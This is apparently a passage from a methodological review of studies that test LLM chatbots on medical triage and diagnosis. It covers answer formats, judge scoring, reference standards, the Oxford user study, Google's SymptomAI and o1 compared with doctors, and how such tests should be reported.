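This time free text scored slightly lower than the original prompt, 78.7% against 81.8%. The patient-style wording probably didn't cause the drop, since the same messages scored highest when the models had to answer with a letter. The team withdrew its general claim that natural interaction improves triage accuracy and added "only" to the paper's title.

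The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to small models whose internal activity they could inspect. With patient-style messages, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% when answering by letter and 71.7% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% by letter and 71.7% in free text. Part of the smaller model's problem was the answer key, since shuffling which letter stood for which advice raised its letter score to 69.8%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. It could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in either format while the models processed the case, but the signal was weaker when the models began their answer. This fits the idea that the format affects the choice of answer more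 than the reading of the case, although it does not prove that the models use that signal.

### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

Free-text answers, unlike letter answers, have to be interpreted before they can be placed on the triage scale. In the second Macquarie study, two of the models being tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also did this conversion. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if the patient's condition changed.

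The scale has no level between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("go to the ER now"). In free text, the models typically told the asthma patient without test results to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. They told the ketoacidosis patient without test results to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges usually scored such answers as C, which counts as under-triage when the correct answer is D. Every emergency that the judges marked as under-triaged in free text had received a C.

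That advice could work well for the patient with ketoacidosis, since a high reading would send them to hospital within minutes. But a patient who skips the check and books a late-afternoon appointment loses hours. The model's answer gets the same score in either case, and would also get that score if the model had said to see a doctor the day after tomorrow.

A keyword search found conditional plans of this kind in 60% of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. The Mount Sinai prompt ruled out questions, and the Macquarie study never let the patient reply. A scorer who has to assign one letter to the start of a conversation must decide which part of it to count.

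The two judges gave different levels to 11.5% of these answers, but they could disagree much more on a single case. For example, six models gave free-text answers to the ketoacidosis case in its original wording, without test results. One judge counted one answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five.

A doctor on the team then reviewed 24 answers, many chosen because they were hard to score. For 15 disputed answers, the doctor recorded what the model had recommended and what would have been appropriate. The doctor's reading of the model's recommendation always matched that of at least one judge, but the doctor's own choice fell within Mount Sinai's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the reference standard. The doctor did not think the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed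 the emergency room. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three who had consulted guidelines, but it matters because 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses in the original study concerned that patient.

However, format and scoring do not explain the whole result. ChatGPT Health chose its letters itself, so no judge could have misread them. The six Macquarie models chose D in all 12 runs of the original baseline prompt for asthma with test results, while ChatGPT Health chose C. According to the study log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than OpenAI's best at the time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes asthma responses in which ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A patient told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours may well wait until the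 next day.

The Mount Sinai team also checked whether a crisis-line banner appeared when patients mentioned suicidal thoughts, which can be measured without a triage scale. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to one patient who had not identified a method, and in none of the 64 responses to two patients who had. The dispute over letters has little bearing on this finding, but the finding comes from only seven scenarios.

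The Macquarie study obtained a fresh answer in each format, so a change in the score could reflect different advice, different scoring, or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to score the same answers by several methods. The study shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT Health would fail in ordinary use.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

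In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) also used four levels of urgency and a single message, but tested many more emergencies. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette for each combination at each level of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot.

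The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 3% to 8%. The researchers accounted for the repeated use of the same 28 emergencies and 15 chatbots, and their interval is 1.8% to 15.9%. That is wide, but it rules out a rate like 52% for this kind of case and prompt.

At the other levels, 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended care that was too urgent. Accuracy was 19.6% for patients who should be seen within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best on the second-lowest level of its scale. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. All the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels, so a low miss rate may partly reflect a more cautious cutoff.

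The researchers checked their reference standard with 50 outside clinicians, who each rated some of the vignettes. Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.50, far below the 0.90 at Mount Sinai. Psychiatric urgency may be harder to judge, and these clinicians had only a case summary and the definitions of the levels. When the researchers counted a vignette as an emergency only if at least 75% of the clinicians who rated it chose the top level, under-triage rose from 5.5% to 8.1%.

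The researchers also repeated the test without the four levels, asking each chatbot for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek care. An LLM judge converted the sentences to levels, with separate codes for advice that gave no timing or did not fit the scale. Two human coders checked a sample of 240 and agreed with the judge 81.6% of the time and with each other 82.6% of the time. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies in this format, compared with 94.4% with the four levels. Free text did not reduce recognition of emergencies, probably because a single sentence with a stated time leaves little room for a conditional plan.

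### What a triage test should report

To be usable, an emergency rate needs to be reported with the number of different emergencies tested and the result for each one. A tool that misses half of all emergencies still has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four independent ones right. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a tool would have to get about 60 different emergencies right with no misses. Variants and repeat runs help test consistency, but they aren't additional emergencies, and the confidence interval shouldn't count them as such.

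The report should include the full prompt and give results for the same cases in at least two answer formats. If the rate is 17% in one format and 50% in another, readers need both figures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues also recommend reporting cases with and without test results separately.

Answers that do not fit the scale need their own categories. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of 960 responses, and Jia and colleagues counted these separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on breathing problems, separately reports exact matches, acceptable alternatives, severe under-triage and replies with no explicit recommendation. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level exactly in 77.3% of replies and gave either an exact match or an acceptable alternative in 88.7%. "Be seen today" should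 be a level on the scale, or at least be counted separately, so that readers can decide whether to treat it as a miss.

If judges convert free text to triage levels, the report should give the rate under each judge and compare a sample of their ratings with human ratings. It should also state how far doctors agreed on the correct levels, and whether the rate changes when other doctors set them. It should report over-triage as well as under-triage, because a tool can avoid every miss by sending everyone to hospital. It should name the product, its version and the test dates, since results from a general model may not apply to a health product built on a different one.

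Symptom checkers still need to be tested while asking their own questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every tool can get the same facts if it asks for them, and scoring only the advice at the end of the conversation. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field and say their own work lacks it too.

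## What happens when members of the public operate the tool

A symptom checker can help only if the user gives it the right facts and then uses its answer. In the Oxford study that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, three LLMs working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. A control group that mostly searched the web did better than the chatbot users.

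### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people might face at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they all agreed which of five courses of action was best: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (a family doctor), urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. Any condition on any of their lists counted as relevant, which is a generous standard.

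Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. The doctors deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of the five courses of action and named every condition they considered relevant to that choice. The list of conditions was scored as correct if it contained at least one match.

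### Where the accuracy was lost

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

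On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested without users, but in about 69% when people typed the messages. Users did so in their final answers in at most about 35% of cases. Of the users whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half reported one.

Some of this loss may come from how the researchers measured it. They asked the models directly for conditions, while a user who asks only what to do may get sensible advice without a diagnosis. Some participants may also have stopped after entering one condition. But the control group filled in the same form, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, roughly 47% of the control group did.

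The models were much weaker at triage, averaging 56.3% on their own, compared with 20% for random guessing. Participants chose the right course of action in about 43% of cases, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. With 600 responses per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. In all four groups, participants tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

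User error explains less of the triage result than of the diagnosis result. Even if every participant had given the tool every fact and followed its advice exactly, more than four in ten would still have chosen the wrong course of action.

### Information that users leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a conversation about a scenario in which the patient had gallstones. The participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came back, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The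 scenario included the missing details, but a lay person could easily fail to see that they mattered.

Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o that they had a bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. It advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital immediately. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking* (2026) presents this as a difference between a "terrible" headache and the "worst headache ever". But the participant who got the correct advice had also said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The other participant left this out, though GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, the advice to rest was poor, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis.

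In other conversations, the models themselves made mistakes. In two, the model gave a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another two, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British user part of a US phone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

In *AI medical chatbots*, a BMJ column, Salisbury (2026) objects to the researchers' question about why "humans fail" with these tools. She argues that patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, and that working this out is part of a doctor's skill. Bean largely agrees, and told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Salisbury doubts that LLMs have the clinical reasoning for this, although the chatbots that Breda and colleagues tested did better when they interviewed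 the user. She also writes that the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were, but that finding was about the participants' final answers, and the control group had the same tendency.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague worry and a case description a clinician could use. The paper tests how a model handles this gap by scoring whether it asks key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

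### Correct suggestions that users do not take up

The Oxford chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34% relevant conditions, so users could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

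A German trial with 600 lay people, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested how people respond to a tool's advice. Participants read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice that the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, and chose again. Participants did not have to describe symptoms to the tool, so their omissions could not affect the result.

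Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before, 54.2% after). Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that needed only self-care, where accuracy rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. In those same cases, ChatGPT's advice lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 8.1%. This is the best evidence that a symptom checker can improve lay people's decisions. However, the researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, and they entered the symptoms themselves using standard forms.

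The paper also reports how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, but those counts don't fit its other results. It lists 170 Ada users who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice. But an initial accuracy of 53.2% means that only about 141 of the 301 started with a wrong answer. A safer measure of uptake is the share of people who changed their choice of care level after seeing the advice, which was only 27% with Ada and 17% with ChatGPT.

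Interviews with another 24 people, who used the tools themselves, help explain why advice often had little effect. Participants compared the advice with their own experience and readily accepted it when the two matched. When it contradicted their first impression or listed many possible causes, some stopped weighing it and decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant was fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Participants also found it useful that Ada gave numbers with its suggestions, such as how many out of 100 people with these symptoms have a given condition.

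### Exam questions and simulated users did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether testing the models on exam questions would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. Some of the exam scores are based on very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for the brain haemorrhage), so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

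The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 simulated conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for people, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, compared with about 43% for people. They also behaved far more uniformly, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

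A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if people struggled with the same scenarios as the simulated users. The researchers tested this with a regression, whose slope shows how many points people's accuracy rises for each one-point rise in the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulation does not predict people's accuracy. For the three models, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for triage, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship remains possible for some models. But a developer who had relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well people do and had little idea which scenarios they would find difficult.

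### How far the result reaches

The participants were not ill, and Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out in The Star's report that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could bias the result in either direction. Someone in pain knows where it hurts, can answer questions a scenario does not cover, and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. But they may also be frightened, and they have no written summary to copy from.

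People also leave out information when they use chatbots outside experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users may unintentionally omit context and receive misleading answers as a result. Users also asked leading questions, which can prompt a chatbot to agree with what they already believe.

Newer models have since replaced those in the study. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the study. More questions should reduce missing information. There is less reason to expect better triage, because newer ChatGPT models did no better overall than older ones when Kopka and colleagues tested them. The Oxford percentages are therefore out of date for today's chatbots, but only tests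 with people can show whether a better model has closed the gap.

The control group could search the web, which made the comparison realistic because many people would otherwise do the same. The NHS website is a strong alternative, so people in countries without an equivalent might gain more from a chatbot. On their project's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this only in part. The control group was better at naming conditions but no better at triage, and no group had to rely on judgment alone, so the study can't show whether chatbots are better than no help. Repeating the study would be harder now because search engines often put an AI-written answer above the links. These answers were still in limited use in 2024.

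### Attempts to repeat it

The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Reuters. The closest study to a replication so far is a Chinese trial that compared the Chinese LLM DeepSeek with ordinary search engines. Its registry entry, reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025), lists an enrolment of 6,360 adults and 48 vignettes, 12 for each of four levels of urgency. Participants answered once without help and again after using their assigned tool. Comparing the two answers shows how much each tool changes a person's decision, which the Oxford study could not measure.

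The trial finished in July 2025, but its registry entry contains no results. The researchers registered it in November, four months after it ended, so readers can't verify that they chose the outcomes in advance. They also excluded people who finished in under 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group or under 180 seconds in the search group. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but if the rule removed more careless users from one group than from the other, the groups would no longer be comparable.

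In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google tested a chatbot designed to draw out missing context from people asking about their own health. Participants rated it more helpful than the standard model. The study measured their opinions, so it is unclear whether they made better decisions.

### What a user test before release should contain

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* compares user tests with the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. A reply on BJGP Life, a British general practice site, argues that LLMs should for now be used as secretaries and assistants, and that far more research is needed on how people interact with them before they become a patient's first point of contact. Neither sets out a full protocol, but the strengths and gaps of these studies suggest what one should include.

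Participants should resemble the people who will use the product. Online panels are quick and cheap, but their members are used to following written instructions on a screen. The average participant in the German trial was about 31, while many of the people who most need medical advice are much older. A test should also recruit older people, people who read with difficulty and people who are not fluent in the tool's language, and report their results separately. It should also count the participants who give up. In the Oxford study, 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, but they were spread fairly evenly across the four groups.

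The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses. A rise from 43% to 50% requires about 790 per group, and a rise from 43% to 48% about 1,550. If the developer wants to make a claim about emergencies, the emergency cases alone have to reach these numbers. Extra participants also can't make up for a narrow set of scenarios, and ten is few for a tool that accepts any complaint.

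Participants should use the actual product and describe the problem in their own words. The scenario they are given should preferably come from a real patient, contain irrelevant details and avoid medical terms that participants could copy. It should also include answers to likely follow-up questions.

The control group should use whatever people use now, and the researchers should record what its members used. Every participant should also give an answer before using any tool. The researchers can then count how many people changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the tool, and how many did the reverse. An average can hide these changes when they cancel out.

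The main outcome should be the user's decision about care, scored against an answer that doctors agreed on beforehand, with under-triage and over-triage reported separately. Satisfaction is a poor substitute because users can favor a tool that hasn't helped them. In the Oxford study, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they did no better at triage and were worse at naming conditions.

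Researchers should also score the model without users, and score the advice it gave in each conversation, because the fix depends on where accuracy is lost. Developers need to make the chatbot ask better questions if users leave out the key symptom, or present its advice more clearly if users don't act on correct advice.

Publishing the conversations lets others look for causes that the original team missed. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a checklist designed for doctors to assess the communication in 12 of the Oxford conversations. They sometimes interpreted the same behaviour differently. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw hostility. A test that scores how a chatbot communicates therefore needs agreed definitions and at least two raters, as well as a record of whether the user made the right decision.

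## Choosing the clinicians, their information and the correct diagnosis

Developers of symptom checkers often want to say that their product is as good as a doctor. Whether a study supports this depends on which doctors took part, what they could see and ask, and who decided what was wrong with the patient. Google's SymptomAI study is a useful example because it used real people's symptoms and reported that the chatbot's lists of diagnoses were clearly more accurate than those of family doctors, with an odds ratio of 2.56.

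### How the comparison worked

Breda and colleagues enrolled about 40,000 Fitbit users between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation with the chatbot. Participants saw a list of possible diagnoses during the conversation. Those who had already seen a clinician about the symptoms could report the clinician's diagnosis immediately, and the others got a reminder two weeks later. Of the 1,228 people who reported a usable diagnosis, the comparison with doctors covers only the 517 who had done so by the time the doctors began their work.

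For each case, two of three family doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's diagnoses blacked out, and each listed five possible diagnoses without looking anything up. The third doctor then received the two doctors' lists and the chatbot's, in random order and in the same format, and ranked them without knowing who had written which. Breda and colleagues report that the chatbot's list came first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. After ranking the lists, the third doctor learned the diagnosis the participant had reported and marked where it appeared on each list, if it did. The doctors rotated, so each wrote lists for two-thirds of the cases and judged the other third.

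### Versions that asked questions

Of the five versions of the chatbot, the four that questioned the user were each significantly more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Two of the four used the history-taking questions taught to medical students. One of these followed a fixed list, and the other could skip irrelevant questions. The remaining two chose their own questions, and one showed provisional diagnoses after every answer. The reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with questions the model chose.

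Asking questions probably helps, but the versions also had different instructions for listing diagnoses. The instructions, which Breda and colleagues print, required the four questioning versions to finish with five diagnoses, while the user-led one only had to give "a list of potential matching conditions". That list could be shorter and so less likely to include the right answer.

Random assignment also only partly protects this comparison from bias. The study randomly assigned 13,917 people to the two versions, but the accuracy figures include only those who later reported a diagnosis and whose conversation contained enough information to attempt one. This filter may well have removed more conversations from the user-led version, where people could stop after a few words. If so, the benefit of asking questions is larger than reported.

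### What an odds ratio of 2.56 means

The chatbot and the doctors diagnosed the same people, so the researchers compared their diagnoses case by case with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The counts below are invented.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 270 | 100 | 370 |
| Chatbot wrong | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 500 |

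The chatbot is right in 74% of cases and the doctor in 62%. In 360 cases they were both right or both wrong, and those cases say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 140. If the two were equally good, each of those 140 cases would be like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 70–70. It is 100–40. The usual test statistic is

(100 − 40)² / (100 + 40) = 25.7

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Breda and colleagues used the exact version of the test, which works out the coin-toss probability directly. Here it is less than one in a million.

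The odds ratio is 100 / 40, or 2.5, but this does not mean that the chatbot is two and a half times as accurate. If instead both were right in 440 cases, the chatbot alone in 25, the doctor alone in 10 and neither in 25, the odds ratio would still be 2.5, but the chatbot's accuracy would be 93% and the doctor's 90%. An odds ratio from paired data is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracy figures. The odds ratio for SymptomAI implies that when only one of the two had the reported diagnosis on its list, it was the chatbot about 72% of the time.

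Each case had two doctors' lists, so the researchers picked one of the two at random, ran the test, repeated this 1,000 times and reported the median. This compares the chatbot with a typical doctor in the group, not the best one. The p-value (below 0.001) applies only to these three doctors. More patients would make the comparison with them more precise, but finding out whether the chatbot would beat family doctors in general would require testing more doctors.

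### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Sometimes the two-way comparison comes out close, and the developer reports that the tool performed as well as doctors because the difference was not significant. The study may simply have been too small to detect one. Suppose that 100 patients take part, and that the tool alone is right in 12 cases and the doctor alone in 14. The tool is 2 percentage points less accurate, which is nowhere near significant. The 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

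−2 ± 1.96 × √(12 + 14 − (12 − 14)² / 100) = −2 ± 10

so the tool could be 12 points worse than the doctor, or 8 points better.

To show that a tool is not meaningfully worse than a doctor, researchers need a non-inferiority test. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, and then have to show that even the largest loss in the interval is smaller than that. With a margin of 5 points, the study of 100 patients fails. With 2,000 patients and the same proportions, the interval runs from −4.2 to +0.2 points, and the tool passes. With 5,000, the tool would be significantly worse than the doctor but still non-inferior, because the interval would exclude both zero and a 5-point loss.

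Researchers can't derive the right margin from statistics. A margin of five percentage points allows one more patient in every 20 to get a list without the right diagnosis, which may be tolerable for colds but is not for meningitis. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make almost any tool pass.

The SymptomAI paper makes this mistake on a small scale. It describes the versions that chose their own questions as "comparable" to those with standard questions because their results, 72.1% and 77.5%, did not differ significantly (p = 0.235). If the 517 cases were spread evenly over the five versions, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 14 points worse to 3 points better. A developer who dropped the standard questions on this evidence could therefore make a symptom checker considerably worse.

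### Doctors who could not ask

The doctors in the SymptomAI study worked from transcripts, so they could not ask about a symptom the chatbot had overlooked, look at a rash or press on a sore abdomen. Dermatologists are similarly restricted when researchers show them only a photograph of a mole. The chatbot was built to work from a finished transcript, which family doctors rarely do.

Breda and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small. When they looked only at the conversations that the judging doctors considered complete enough for an accurate diagnosis, the chatbot was still ahead. They also cite earlier research with actors playing patients, in which an AI drew out symptoms about as well as clinicians did.

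In another check, however, the doctors and the chatbot did about equally well on cases where the doctors were confident in their own lists. The chatbot did better only where the doctors felt neutral or unsure. The paper's interpretation is that the chatbot copes well with scant information, which may be right. But an unsure doctor in a clinic would normally ask another question, examine the patient or order a test, and the doctors in this study could do none of these. The result is evidence that the chatbot makes better guesses than these doctors from the same text, but it is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot compares with a visit to the doctor. Testing that requires doctors to see the patients themselves, as they did in a later clinic study of AMIE, another Google chatbot.

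### Who says what the diagnosis was

SymptomAI's reference standard was the diagnosis that participants said they had received, and people misremember diagnoses or pass on a first guess that the clinician later revised. One participant told the chatbot only about a headache and a year of fatigue, then reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder that neither a chatbot nor a doctor could have identified from those symptoms. The clinician may also have been wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error.

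Random errors in the reported diagnoses lower the scores of both chatbots and doctors. If one in ten reported diagnoses is wrong, and neither the chatbot nor the doctor lists the wrong ones, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 80% scores 72% and a doctor with a true accuracy of 70% scores 63%. The chatbot's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9, so random errors alone can't explain why it scored higher.

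More worryingly, the chatbot may have influenced the answer. Many participants saw its list before they saw a clinician, so they could have mentioned its suggestions at the appointment or mistakenly reported one of them two weeks later. The doctors' lists could not have affected the answer in this way because participants never saw them.

As a check, the team also surveyed 1,509 people from a commercial research panel who had recently received a diagnosis and had never used SymptomAI. The chatbot's top five included the reported diagnosis for 77.7% of them and 72.6% of the Fitbit users. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables, including a breakdown by illness, agree on this order.) In a sample of 445 panel members, the chatbot and the doctors both scored much as they had in the main study. The chatbot's lead over the doctors therefore probably doesn't depend on participants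 having seen its list. But everyone on the panel already knew their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, and may have emphasised the ones that fitted it.

Another LLM matched the diagnoses for these larger groups. It agreed well with the doctors but accepted somewhat more matches, so both percentages may be a little high. The odds ratio of 2.56 isn't affected because it comes from the doctors' own matching.

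Only 8.8% of participants reported a diagnosis. The team compared them with the rest and found only small differences in age, weight and type of illness. Women made up 77% of those with a diagnosis and 68% of all participants. A model built to predict who would report a diagnosis did little better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.59. These checks covered participants' characteristics and the conditions the chatbot suggested, but not how ill participants were. Someone whose cough cleared up in three days would have had no diagnosis to report, so the study provides almost no evidence about people for whom "stay at home" is the right advice.

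The usual alternative to self-report is a panel of doctors who decide the correct diagnosis, which avoids losing cases when patients drop out. But if the panel sees only the same text as the clinicians and symptom checkers being tested, it can't know what a blood test would have shown. A symptom checker that reasons like the panel will then score well even on cases where both are wrong.

The third option is to wait and have doctors review everything later added to the patient's medical record. This adds information that neither the tool nor the comparator had, so it can show that both were wrong. But follow-up is slow, loses patients who recover or go elsewhere, and depends on which tests the patient's own doctors ordered. The illness can also change in the meantime. If someone had a cold on the day of the conversation but has pneumonia by the time of the diagnosis, a correct answer of "cold"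 will look wrong.

A study as large as SymptomAI could have combined these methods. Checking even 100 self-reported diagnoses against medical records would have given an estimate of how often participants misreported them.

### OpenAI's o1 on written cases

The best-known recent comparison with doctors, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), used follow-up to establish the correct diagnosis. It tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases and on the records of emergency patients in Boston. *Science* published the final version in April 2026, without "superhuman" in the title.

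The written cases included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An early version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. The study compared o1 with the older GPT-4 on these puzzles and did not have doctors attempt them.

Some of the cases might have been in o1's training data, so the researchers compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that was not significant. But the percentages imply only 109 older cases and 34 newer ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −10 to +23 points. Memorisation could therefore have raised the score substantially without this check detecting it.

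Lenient scoring can also make such puzzles easier than they look. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of 50 newer puzzles, up to about 40 words. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but ranked it first in only 12%.

For two other sets of written cases, the comparison was with doctors' scores from earlier studies. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the median score was 86% for o1 and 34% for doctors who could use ordinary reference sources. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, which reduces the risk that o1 had memorised them, the median was 97% for o1 and 74% for doctors.

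The paper describes o1 as performing "comparably" to both the doctors and GPT-4 on those six cases, because neither difference was significant. Compared with the doctors, o1 scored 20.2 points higher, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. This nearly rules out o1 being worse than the doctors and would meet a non-inferiority margin of even one point, though the researchers had set no margin. Its lead over GPT-4 was 4.4 points, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7, so it could have been much worse than GPT-4.

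### The emergency room patients

For the emergency room experiment, Brodeur and colleagues picked 80 patients at random from those admitted to one Boston hospital over two weeks, and could retrieve the records of 79. They used the text in the records available at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two doctors listed up to five diagnoses. The table shows how often the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

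| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published version covers 76 patients, with similar results. Its first-stage figures were 67% for o1 and 55% and 50% for the doctors, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

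At the first stage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than Doctor 1. Whether chance could explain that lead depends on how many patients only o1 got right and how many only the doctor got right, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If those counts were 9 and 0, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.004. If they were 20 and 11, p is about 0.15. At the two later stages, o1's lead over Doctor 1 was smaller than the gap between the two doctors, so a different pair of doctors could have changed the result there.

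Both doctors were internists, who mostly treat patients after admission. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects to this choice in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* and notes that o1's advantage disappeared at the stage where internists normally take over. That fits her objection, but the gap would also narrow if the fuller records made the diagnosis easier for everyone.

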